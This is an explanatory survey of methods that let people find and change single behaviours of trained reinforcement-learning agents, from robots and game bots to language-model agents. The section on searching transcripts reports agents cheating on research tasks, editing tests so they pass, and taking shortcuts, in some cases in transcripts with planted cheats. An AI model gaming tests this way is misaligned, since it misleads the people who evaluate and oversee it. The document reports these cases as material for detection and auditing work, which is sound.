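# User-Facing Interventions on Individual Behaviours of Large Reinforcement Learning Agents

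## What does it mean to change one behaviour of a trained agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a number that scores what happened, and observes the result before picking again. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines the agent's goal as maximising its return, the sum of the rewards it collects. Training produces a policy, a network that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over its next actions, written $\pi(a \mid o)$ for action $a$ and observation $o$. A rollout, which many papers call a "trajectory", is a record of one run, with its observations, actions and rewards in order.

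Suppose a company trains a small wheeled robot to carry parcels from the street to front doors. The reward is a point for each parcel delivered, minus a little for every second taken. After training, the robot delivers nearly everything on time. It also drives through a flower bed whenever one lies between it and the door, because that way is shorter and the reward doesn't account for flowers. The owner of the house wants to keep this robot but have it go round the flower bed.

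The robot's policy is a neural network. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. A camera image enters the network as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds, using the weights, and passes its results to the next. These intermediate results are called activations, and they change with each image.

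*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods for adapting a trained model by where they act. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning continues the training and so changes the weights, and steering changes the activations while the network runs, without altering the weights. The manufacturer could add a penalty for flowers and fine-tune the robot, but full fine-tuning is expensive, and the paper lists lost skills and unintended drift among the known risks. These drawbacks have led to interest in steering and in weight edits, which are small, lasting changes to the parameters aimed at one behaviour.

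### What counts as a behaviour

A behaviour is a recurring pattern in what the agent does in a describable class of situations. Crossing a flower bed once could be an accident caused by a dirty lens. A behaviour is longer than a single action and much narrower than the whole policy. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath et al., 2025) cuts recorded runs into segments and groups the similar ones. In a small grid world with lava, the groups included crossing the lava, running into a wall and exploring. One run usually contains several behaviours, so a user who points to a bad run has not yet identified which behaviour is the problem.

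*Fig* (2026) describes a tool for provoking chosen behaviours in agents that play text games. It has a useful format for specifying a behaviour: a definition, a condition that elicits it and a signature to look for. For the robot, the definition might be "drives over planted ground", the condition "a bed lies on the straight line to the door", and the signature "wheels inside the bed's outline". Writing this down requires deciding how broad a class of behaviour to define. The robot may take the straight line over anything its wheels can cross, including wet cement, and have no habit specific to flowers.

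Changing a behaviour involves three tasks: identifying the pattern and when it occurs, isolating the weights or activations that produce it, and modifying it. People can skip the second task, as they do when they add "keep off the flowers" to a written instruction. But a wrong guess about the cause wastes the intervention, even when the only thing to edit is text. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Ripples*, adapt agents by editing their prompts, and they point out that a low reward shows that a run failed but not which instruction was responsible. Their system therefore decides separately what failed, where to edit and whether to keep the edit.

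Isolating a behaviour is difficult in a way specific to agents, because a difference in activations may reflect the result of a choice rather than what led to it. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) trains a policy to reach a goal in a grid world with two routes, then tries to make it prefer one. A common method takes the difference between the average activations from runs with the wanted behaviour and those from runs with the unwanted one. At the fork, however, the policy receives the same observation whichever route it is about to take, so the activations are identical and their difference is zero. Any difference the method finds comes from squares after the fork, when the choice has already been made. In the paper's tests, the method barely changed the route preference. In the garden example, it would find activations for "petals in the camera image", which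 appear only once the robot is already in the bed. This argument assumes that the policy reacts only to its current observation. A policy with memory, or one that writes out a plan first, may show signs of the choice in its activations before it acts.

### What a good change has to achieve

An intervention has to pass five tests. For the robot they come out as follows.

- It works: at the house where the owner complained, the robot keeps off the bed.
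- It generalises: the robot also keeps off beds in gardens that played no part in making the change.
- It is specific: other habits stay as they were, such as giving way to children or crossing lawns where that is allowed.
- It preserves competence: the parcels still arrive, in about the same time.
- It can be undone: the owner can switch the change off and have the old robot back.

Most of this list comes from research on correcting single facts in language models. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) traces three of the measures to a 2022 paper by Mitchell and colleagues: reliability (the edited answer appears), generalisability (the edit holds for equivalent inputs) and locality (unrelated answers do not change). *SCAN* (2026), which presents a method for making many such corrections in succession, adds general ability, measured with broad tests of knowledge and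 reasoning. Reversibility comes from a list proposed by Ostermann and colleagues. The vocabulary is not settled. Ostermann and colleagues, for example, use "reliability" to mean stable behaviour under repeated trials, which differs from its meaning in research on correcting facts.

Generalisation and specificity conflict, and no measurement can determine where one should end and the other begin. The owner must decide whether a lawn is enough like a flower bed for the change to apply there too. Competence cannot be assessed by the old reward alone, because that reward was based on time and did not account for flowers, so the detour the owner asked for will score slightly worse.

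In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) divide specificity further into three kinds. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated skills, control specificity covers the behaviours closest to the target, and robust specificity covers whether those closely related behaviours survive unusual or hostile conditions. They steered language models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests. The models kept their general skills and largely went on refusing harmful requests, but they became markedly easier to trick into complying through specially worded prompts, which an evaluation using only ordinary harmful requests would have missed.

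*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes a weight edit to a robot policy that misread an instruction. A compact version of the edit, with 0.16% as many parameters as the policy, raised success from 19 to 102 out of 128 trials on held-out starting positions. It made 86 failed trials succeed and 3 successful ones fail. The researchers also applied the edit unchanged to 15 other tasks. It helped on two and did no detectable harm on the rest, though success at putting a cube to the right of a bowl stayed at 0 out of 32. The edit therefore generalised a little but did not teach the robot spatial language.

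For specificity, researchers often want a single number, and the usual one is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy $p$ and an old policy $q$ in the same situation it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The divergence between the action probabilities before and after an edit is zero when nothing has changed. Say the robot used to enter the bed with probability 0.9 and take the path with probability 0.1, and an edit swaps the two. The divergence at that spot is $0.8 \ln 9$, or about 1.76. Everywhere else it should be close to zero. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) uses the measure this way, comparing a model before and after an edit on inputs unrelated to the edit. Poupart and colleagues scale an intervention until the divergence reaches a set value. With that value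 at 0.1, a steering vector of 32 numbers raised the probability of the upper route from 0.43 to 0.80, and the paths stayed about as short as before.

However, the average can be misleading. If the robot makes fifty decisions on its way to the door and only the one at the bed changes, the mean divergence is about 0.035, but the robot takes a different route.

### Why agents are harder to edit than classifiers

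An agent's actions change what it observes next, whereas a photo classifier's labels don't affect which photo it receives next. Once the robot goes round the garden bed, it is on a gravel path, approaching the door from the side, perhaps past a hose that it seldom met in training. The delivery may fail there even if the edit works perfectly at the bed.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of how bad this can get. They consider a policy that learns to copy an expert and errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits. Over $T$ steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, its total cost $J$ satisfies

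$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The square is there because a slip can spoil every later step, and each of the $T$ steps is a chance to slip. They note that the bound is tight: there are problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length.

Their subject is imitation, but the same algebra applies to editing if the original policy takes the place of the expert and the edited policy takes the place of the copy. Then $\epsilon$ is the share of situations on old rollouts in which the edited agent acts differently, including the intended changes. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, an old rollout of 20 steps contains on average 0.2 situations in which the edited agent would act differently. The bound still allows an extra cost of 4 over 20 steps, as much as four completely failed steps.

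The same paper also gives a smaller bound. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the copy's own runs, and the expert could recover from any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most $u$, the excess is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 2$ and the same 1% error rate, the bound is 0.4. Testing an edit therefore requires running the edited agent, not just replaying old recordings through the edited network.

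It is less clear how often real agents come near the worst case. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, reports that small mismatches between policies add up to large shifts in the states a long run reaches, and that limiting the mismatch action by action does not prevent this. This is also a reason for caution about KL budgets. By contrast, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), which examined why some robot policies do better when they carry out several planned actions before observing their surroundings again, found that compounding errors explained only part of the advantage. They played a large role only when the policy had learned from as few as 100 demonstrations.

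The effect also appears when the network is unchanged. Mao and colleagues edited only the tool-use part of an agent's prompt, and this changed how the agent later looked up resources and checked its work. They also found an edit that helped on its own but did harm when combined with an earlier one.

A further difficulty is that the effects of an intervention can outlast it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the observation that each decision an agent makes carries state and consequences forward. Undoing an intervention restores the policy, but it does not restore a file the agent has already deleted.

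### Which agents are large

The clearest case today is the language-model agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps and has usually been trained with reinforcement learning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from the older practice of tuning chatbots to human preferences, in which each episode is one prompt and one answer. An agent's episode has many steps, and the agent sees only part of the situation. Besides producing text, it can take actions that fetch information or change its environment.

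The flower-bed problem fits these systems closely. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each action is a whole tool call, and the reward arrives only at the end of the rollout, as a weighted sum of criteria fixed in advance. A bad habit that doesn't affect those criteria therefore doesn't lower the agent's reward.

Robot models are the other large group. Many of them learn by imitating human demonstrations and never collect a reward, so calling them reinforcement learning agents stretches the term. They belong here because they are also policies whose actions change what they observe. Steering and weight edits also operate on the finished network, regardless of how it was trained. An imitation-trained robot has no reward to check an edit against, so testers have to count completed tasks.

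The networks differ enormously in size. The maze-solving network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) has 3.5 million parameters. The robot policy with the misread instruction has roughly 3.3 billion. Ostermann and colleagues put the language model DeepSeek-V3 at 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion, nearly 300,000 times as many as the maze-solving network.

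### Who can change what

"User" covers people with very different access. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes between Anthropic, the operators who build products on its interface, and the end users of those products. OpenAI has a similar division but calls the middle group developers. Here, "developer" means whoever trained the model.

| Who | What they can normally change | What they could do about the flower bed |
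|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations, training data, prompts, settings | Retrain the robot, edit its weights or steer it |
| Operator | Standing instructions, tools, the settings the developer exposes | Add "keep to paved ground" to every job |
| End user | Their own requests and the product's controls | Ask for the path, or press stop |

The distinctions in the table are less clear for models with open weights. Anyone who downloads such a model and has the hardware to run it can access its weights and activations as the developer can, but usually not its training data.

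End users of hosted products have less control, but they can do more than type requests. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) collects examples of products that show a plan and let the user edit it before the agent carries it out. It also lists controls for interrupting an agent mid-task as a possible safeguard. Such controls affect only the current run and don't change how the agent tends to behave in later ones. Requests also have limits, because OpenAI assigns every instruction a level of authority and its models are supposed to follow the higher-level one when instructions conflict.

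Some methods that look like text editing need deeper access than a user has. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tests whether rewriting a robot model's written reasoning changes its movements. The rewriting has to happen after the model produces the reasoning and before it computes the action, which requires control over part of the software that runs the model.

Deeper access to a model does not guarantee a change with fewer side effects, either. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared current steering methods with plain prompting on two language models. Steering did not give a better trade-off between the wanted effect and the side effects on either model, although its strength could be adjusted to produce strong effects.

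## How can a user spot a behaviour and say what should change?

The owner of the parcel robot could see the flattened flowers by looking out of the window. Someone whose agent plays thousands of games, or edits files all night, has to search its rollouts for the behaviour and then describe it precisely enough for a program to act on. Most tools for doing this use only what the agent saw and did, not the network's internals. One example is an interface that researchers built for the game CoinRun.

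### Replays and questions

The simplest tool is a replay viewer. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) provides one for language models that play games drawn in text characters. It shows the board as the model received it, the reasoning the model wrote, the action and the reward. A user who steps through an episode can notice, say, an agent repeating a move that leaves it stuck. *RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) instead plots a whole training run. Its charts of an agent learning to balance a pole on a cart showed that, from about episode 650, the agent's probabilities favoured one action less clearly and its rewards became erratic. A user can see from this which stretch of training to examine, but can't identify a habit from a chart of averages. Neither paper reports a test with users.

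Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022), in *Why? Why not? When?*, let the user ask about a decision. Their program, PolicyExplainer, first sorts situations by how much the choice of action matters in them, using

$$C(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $N$ is the number of actions. A high value means that acting at random there would cost a lot. The user picks a situation and clicks on the agent's action to ask why, or drags from it to another action to ask why not. Clicking an action's icon asks when the agent takes it.

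The answers come from a decision tree, a branching series of tests on features such as position and load, which the researchers train to reproduce the policy's choices. For a "why" question, the program displays the conditions that lead to the action. For "why not", it finds the most similar situation in which the agent would take the other action and displays both sets of conditions. For "when", it displays the three sets of conditions that cover the most situations. In one example, a robot has room for two boxes but carries one at a time. A user who asks why it drove on instead of picking up the second box can see that it picks up boxes only when it is carrying nothing.

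Ten computer science students with little or no background in reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with an older method that answers in text. On average, they took 40 seconds to understand a "why" answer with PolicyExplainer and 98 seconds with the text method. For "when" questions, the times were about equal. The text averages leave out trials that students abandoned. Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines also tried PolicyExplainer, mainly on an agent that recommends drugs to HIV patients. One asked whether the agent could adapt to a physician's response, which PolicyExplainer does not offer.

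The tree agreed with the policy in at least 99% of situations. But the researchers could list every situation (10,368 for the box-carrying robot), and each had features that a person can read. There is no such list for a robot that sees through a camera. The conditions also help to define a habit by describing when it appears, but they don't show what in the network produces it.

### Structured reviews and rules

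Someone who opens a viewer with many panels may not know where to start. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues adapt the after-action review, a US Army procedure from the 1970s for working out what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. Their agent plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy troops for two lanes every 30 seconds. The user looks at charts of the whole game and chooses a decision to examine. Before watching the replay, the user writes down what the agent should do. Afterwards, the user reads a description of what it did, then sees a diagram of the futures it predicted for each possible purchase.

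The paper illustrates this with an invented user called Jane. She sees the opponent massing troops in the bottom lane and expects the agent to respond there, but it spends its money in the top lane. Later in the game, she finds two purchases that differ by a single marine, the weakest unit. The agent gave one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%. The team reports that people found more faults with this method in its earlier studies, but the researchers had selected decisions with known problems for those studies. Finding the right decision in a long game is harder, and the paper's evidence that users can do it is the invented example of Jane.

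*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) checks an agent for the same game against rules. The user writes a condition that should never hold, for example that a base's predicted health exceeds its present health, since bases in this game cannot heal. The program searches the agent's predictions for violations and charts them by decision, and the user can open any violation. The developers tried this on one game lost by an agent that won 80 to 90% of the time. Of the agent's 103,520 predicted transitions in that game, 26,540 had the enemy's top base gaining health, an error that a win rate would not have revealed.

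Seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course then spent up to an hour and a half writing 126 rules. Of these, 98 followed from the game's rules, 12 expressed reasonable suspicions, and 16 were mistaken, so a violation sometimes shows an error in the user's understanding rather than the agent's. The method needs an agent that plans over game states a person can read. It also tests the agent's predictions rather than its actions, so a robot that correctly predicts it will flatten the tulips violates none of these rules.

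### Questioning and patching a Super Mario bot

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) uses one sentence template for both the question and the repair. The bot plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* When a player sees it run into an enemy and die, she pauses the game, moves back along a timeline to the frame where the trouble began, selects "Why didn't" and chooses "jump right" from a menu. About five seconds later she can read an explanation.

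The template has slots for two features of the scene, a likelihood, a judgement of safe or dangerous, an action and a goal. Filled in, it might state that because a nearby square is empty and the enemy is far ahead, running right is certain to be safe, and that the plan is to run right in order to make progress. The program fills each slot by calculation:

- The two features are the ones that occur most often in situations of similar value where the bot takes the same action.
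- The likelihood is a probability from the bot's learned model of the game, put into words. Anything above 0.9 becomes "certain".
- The goal is whichever part of the reward accumulates most when the program simulates the next two seconds.

For a "why didn't" question, the program also compares the outcomes of the two actions and looks for a change in the scene that would make the bot take the suggested one.

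The player repairs the bot by editing the sentence. For example, if she wants the bot to deal with enemies that come from behind, she sets the features to an enemy behind Mario, the action to a jump on the spot and the goal to killing an enemy. The program then builds a patch in four steps.

1. It creates a small practice environment from situations that match her features.
2. The bot practises there, with her goal as the only reward. For the first few steps it always takes her suggested action. After that it follows its old policy, except that with probability $\psi$ it acts at random. This probability starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 after each failure.
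3. Once the bot has reached the goal three times, the program computes a new policy from what happened in practice.
4. It overwrites the old policy in every situation in the game that matches the features. It also adjusts the old estimates of how good those situations are, $V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + 0.1\,V_{\text{fix}}(s)$, where $V_{\text{fix}}$ holds the estimates from practice.

This takes 5 to 30 seconds on a laptop. The suggested action only guides the practice, so the finished patch can use a better action found during practice. Overwriting works well because the policy assigns one action to each combination of features, like entries in a table. A neural network has no such entry to replace, because it uses the same weights for many situations.

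Arzate Cruz and Igarashi gave 13 people without expertise in reinforcement learning a level designed to make the bot fail in three places. All knew the game, and about three fifths had a background in computer science. Twelve got the bot to finish the level, and the three repairs took 24.67 minutes on average. Eight made every change they wanted. Most said it was very important to find the exact frame where the unwanted action begins. Nine used only "why didn't" questions. For comparison, the researchers trained eight new bots with altered rewards, which took three to seven hours. Two still had all three faults, and the other six had only one, running into enemies when coins were overhead.

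These results support the patching more than the explanations. No group made repairs without reading explanations first, and when asked which parts helped, most people named the slots for the action and the goal, where they enter their own wishes. The study also did not measure how a patch changed the bot's behaviour in other situations. A patch for "enemy behind Mario" also applies at the edge of a cliff unless the player mentions the cliff in the sentence. The researchers warn that patches with conflicting goals can produce new unwanted behaviour, that changing the bot's overall style this way is difficult, and that an expert has to design the features by hand. Users could express only wishes that the menus had words for.

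### Five ways to state a wish

The edited sentence states the user's wish in several ways at once. Its features form the condition of a rule, its action is a very short demonstration, and it names a goal. Each of these leaves part of the wish unspecified when used alone, as do the other common ways of stating one. The flower bed example shows this.

| Way of stating the wish | What the owner provides | What remains open |
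|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Drives the robot round the bed on the gravel path | Should it avoid flowers, or prefer gravel? |
| Preference between clips | Picks the clip in which the robot goes round, which is also the slower one | Was it the route she liked, or the speed? |
| Rule | "Wheels never inside the bed's outline" | What if the bed blocks the only way to the door? |
| Goal state | A parcel at the door and the flowers intact | May it cross the neighbour's vegetables? |
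| Plain language | "Keep off the flowers" | Do daisies in the lawn count? |

More examples narrow the possibilities if they differ in the right respects. A second demonstration in a garden with no gravel would resolve the ambiguity in the first row of the table, but ten more on the same path would not.

*An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) shows what can happen when the examples lack the right variety. The test is Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags. A user labels video frames as examples or counterexamples of a state such as "level and nearly still". About 400 labels train a classifier, and its output is the reward for learning a simple skill. Once four skills are trained, the user demonstrates a landing by choosing, every few moments, among short clips of what each skill would do next. Each choice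 demonstrates one action and marks it as better than the alternatives.

Defining the skills took about an hour. Eight demonstrations took another 15 minutes, and after 90 minutes of training the agent landed in over 90% of episodes. When the researchers spent 15 minutes choosing between randomly selected clips, without the skills, only one of three runs produced a successful agent. In the other two, the agent learned to hover because the clips never gave the user an informative choice. Simple imitation produced an agent that often crash-landed or missed the target. This is a small case study by the system's designers, but the hovering illustrates a general weakness of preferences, because a user can only prefer behaviour that appears in the clips.

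Users need the least preparation when they can describe the change they want in plain language. But Rahtz and colleagues note that someone must first connect the words to the agent's environment, through demonstrations, examples or rewards. Language models have already learned much of that connection, but users may still mean different things by the same word. For example, a speaker in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on work at the research organisation Transluce, says that people find it hard to agree on a definition of sycophancy, which roughly means telling users what they want to hear. With feature sliders and personality menus, users don't have to put the change into words, but they can only request changes that a designer foresaw.

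### Searching thousands of transcripts

With language-model agents, finding the behaviour is often harder than describing it, because a transcript (the written record of a rollout) can be longer than a novel. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collects 169 transcripts of agents that cheated while running research experiments. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is a cheat. The researchers planted the cheats in 128 of the transcripts, so this proportion partly reflects their design, but a reader would still have to find one command among hundreds.

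*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Transluce's tool for this work. A user might ask whether an agent tried to open files that don't exist. To answer this, a language model reads each transcript separately and notes what the agent did, and a further step groups the notes by cause (Transluce, *Analysis Plans*). Users can now also ask the *Docent Agent* about a whole collection of runs, and it writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Transluce's analysis plans, announced in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), keep an investigation's queries, prompts and outputs together so that someone else can check it.

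Several teams report finding things this way that scores alone did not show. *Analyzing Long Agent Transcripts (Docent)* reports that the tool revealed missing software packages in InterCode, a set of test tasks, and that the solve rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. In a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce reports that the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on another set of tasks. Transluce attributes the drop to timeouts rather than weaker ability. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for its predecessor.

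The closest match to the flower bed example is in an outside team's paper, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), where agents wrote programs to solve logic problems within ten minutes. Many agents misread the instructions and built in a timer that stopped the program just before the limit. The team found this with Docent and fixed it before the full evaluation.

These accounts describe successful uses of the tool, several of them reported by its makers, and don't measure what it misses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent on three sets of tasks, found agents taking shortcuts and guessing, and then checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. This kind of check gives an estimate of how many flags are correct. Counting the misses requires transcripts in which someone already knows where the behaviour is, such as the ones with planted cheats.

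A search also works only if the user thinks of the right question. *Hodoscope* (2026) avoids this by grouping similar actions and looking for groups that are common in one set of runs and rare in another. It compared about 7,000 actions by GPT-5 on ordinary coding tasks with about 26,000 on tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Several kinds of cheating stood out, including edits to the tests. People had already found these patterns by reading whole transcripts, so the result shows that the method saves labour. The method also needs a suitable set of runs for comparison.

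*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an unexpected habit found in training runs with the help of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature tracked agents sending duplicate messages, which was unsurprising because each message earned a small reward. While investigating this by hand, the researchers noticed that an agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. They studied a single environment and left the cause of the duplicate diary entries largely untested.

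Public bodies now use such tools too. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect Scout. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes how it used transcript analysis to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations. *Transect* (2026) builds on Inspect Scout to repeat the same analysis across many long runs and show the results on a shared timeline.

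An agent's habits change during training, so repeating an old search can miss new behaviours. *SearchArt* (2026) therefore updates its automated auditor after each experiment with newly discovered forms of cheating. The researchers test the auditor on old failures, invented cheats and normal runs. The normal runs would show whether the auditor had started to flag cheating where there was none.

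## What did editing small game-playing agents achieve?

Between 2020 and 2025, several research teams changed the inner workings of agents' networks as well as observing the agents. The agents played a single game or controlled a simulated car or robot, and their networks were small enough for a person to look through the activations one group at a time. These early experiments showed that someone could find activations tied to one object, movement or plan, alter them, and get roughly the expected change in behaviour. The field has since moved on to much larger models.

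Most of these agents used convolutional networks, which process images and other grids. Each layer produces a stack of smaller grids called channels. A high number at one position in a channel usually means the pattern the channel responds to, such as a coin, is at the matching place in the image.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In CoinRun, a figure runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. In 2020, researchers trained an agent on it for about 2 billion steps, after which it failed roughly one level in 200. The agent has no memory and chooses each action based on a single small image. Its network outputs action probabilities and a value, which estimates the reward still to come. The coin is the only reward, so the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

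To see which objects raise or lower this value, the researchers used attribution, which divides a network's output among the activations that contributed to it. Let $A(x)$ be the activations of a hidden layer for image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that the value is $F(A(x))$. The attribution is

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The integral raises the layer gradually from zero to its actual activations and averages how sensitive the value is to each activation along the way. The results add up to the difference between the actual value and the value with the whole layer at zero. If those two values are 0.9 and 0.6, the method divides 0.3 among the activations. A coin usually gets a positive share and a buzzsaw a negative one.

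The layer the researchers studied has 32 channels, which is a lot to follow on a screen. So they computed attributions for a few thousand images and used non-negative matrix factorisation to look for a small number of recurring combinations of channels. Each combination is a direction in activation space, and most were close to a single channel. They labelled each direction by looking at the pieces of images that activated it most, and found directions for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Their interface draws these features in different colours over a replay, so a user can step through an episode and see what raised or lowered the value.

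The researchers used this interface to explain several mistakes. In one level, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent couldn't remember it and drifted into it. In another level, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The colours can also mislead. In one image, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one spot and negative attribution right beside it, possibly because the network splits its estimate unevenly among things that tend to appear together.

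The researchers then tested their labels by editing the weights. If $v$ is the direction for buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes the part of any set of activations that lies along $v$ and keeps the rest ($I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing). With two channels and $v = (3, 4)$, for example, the activations $(5, 5)$ become $(0.8, -0.6)$, which have no component along $v$. The researchers multiplied the weights of the next layer, its kernel, by $P$. That layer then ignored the buzzsaw direction. Since $v$ was nearly a single channel, the edit came close to disconnecting that channel.

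They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the cause of each failure, as a percentage of all levels.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

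The first edit raised buzzsaw deaths more than thirtyfold without raising deaths of any other kind. It did not make the agent completely blind to buzzsaws, since it produced only about 39% of the increase that invisible buzzsaws did (last row). The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit but could not get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

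The second edit also raised deaths from enemies moving right, from 0.12% to 0.97%. The researchers note that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have overlooked an enemy moving left and then hit it after it turned. This is plausible, but the edit could instead have partly impaired the detection of right-moving enemies. Sorting the deaths by the enemy's direction when it first came into view would help separate the two explanations.

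Both edits made the agent worse. That is enough to test whether the labels are right, but a user normally wants an improvement, and the researchers left open whether editing could provide one. The equivalent edit to the parcel robot would stop it from detecting flowers, which would not keep it off the flower bed.

### Why varied training may matter

The CoinRun researchers found readable features mainly in one layer, where the network represents objects and their positions. The game randomises its levels at the same scale, by rearranging objects. The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level. They reasoned that an agent can memorise a small number of game levels, but needs features that work in any level if it keeps meeting new arrangements.

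To test this, they trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents per set size. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's eight main features made sense. The figures in the table are averages over the two agents and, in the last column, over both judges as well.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
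| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The two columns rise together, apart from some noise at both ends. In one agent trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. The network's features detected irrelevant background objects.

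The judgements were subjective, however. For one of the 100-level agents, one judge found 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The judges did not know the number of training levels but could sometimes guess it from the value graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, a robot that trained in only a few gardens might have no separate feature for flower beds to edit, because it could have memorised the routes instead.

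### Triggering movements from a keyboard

Two years later, in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) let people control an agent while it was running. They searched the networks of trained simulated cars and walking robots for single units, or artificial neurons, that controlled a movement such as turning or slowing down. These networks receive measurements such as speed and heading instead of images.

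The method assumes that a unit which controls a movement should fluctuate at the same frequencies as that movement. Li and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps.

1. Run the agent for a few episodes and record every unit's activity along with its speed, heading and other physical quantities.
2. Break each recording into short overlapping windows and calculate how strong each frequency is in each window.
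3. For each physical quantity, choose the unit whose frequencies match it most closely.
4. Compare the timing of the two signals to decide whether raising the unit should increase or decrease the quantity.

The last step computes a coefficient $\rho = 1 - |2p|/\pi$ from the average phase difference $p$ between the signals. The coefficient is 1 when the signals rise and fall together and −1 when they move in opposite directions. The unit's new output is $c\rho$, and the researchers usually find the strength $c$ by trial and error. Step 3 always returns a unit, even if no unit controls the movement, so someone has to activate it and watch what happens to confirm the match.

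Each discovered behaviour then gets a key on a keyboard. Pressing the key overwrites the output of one or more units for a while, after which the original policy takes over. To make a two-legged robot do a backflip, for example, the program activates the units for height, pitch and knee force together. This robot had only been rewarded for moving forward during training. The researchers had to set the duration by hand so that the robot would not keep flipping.

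The main test used a driving simulator. The agents trained on 50 maps with light traffic and no obstacles, and the researchers tested them on 20 new maps with about three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five licensed drivers helped by braking or changing lanes when necessary. The results below are for agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

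| Who drives | Maps completed | Average safety cost (mainly collisions) | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 75% | 3.37 | None |
| Agent, with a person taking the wheel when needed | 92% | 0.32 | 30.58 |
| Agent, with a person pressing behaviour keys | 95% | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| Person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.57 |

Much of the improvement over the agent alone comes from the driver's judgement about when to brake. The discovered units let the driver pass on that decision with little effort while the agent keeps steering. The count of human input makes the keys look somewhat better than they are, because one press can trigger a manoeuvre lasting many steps.

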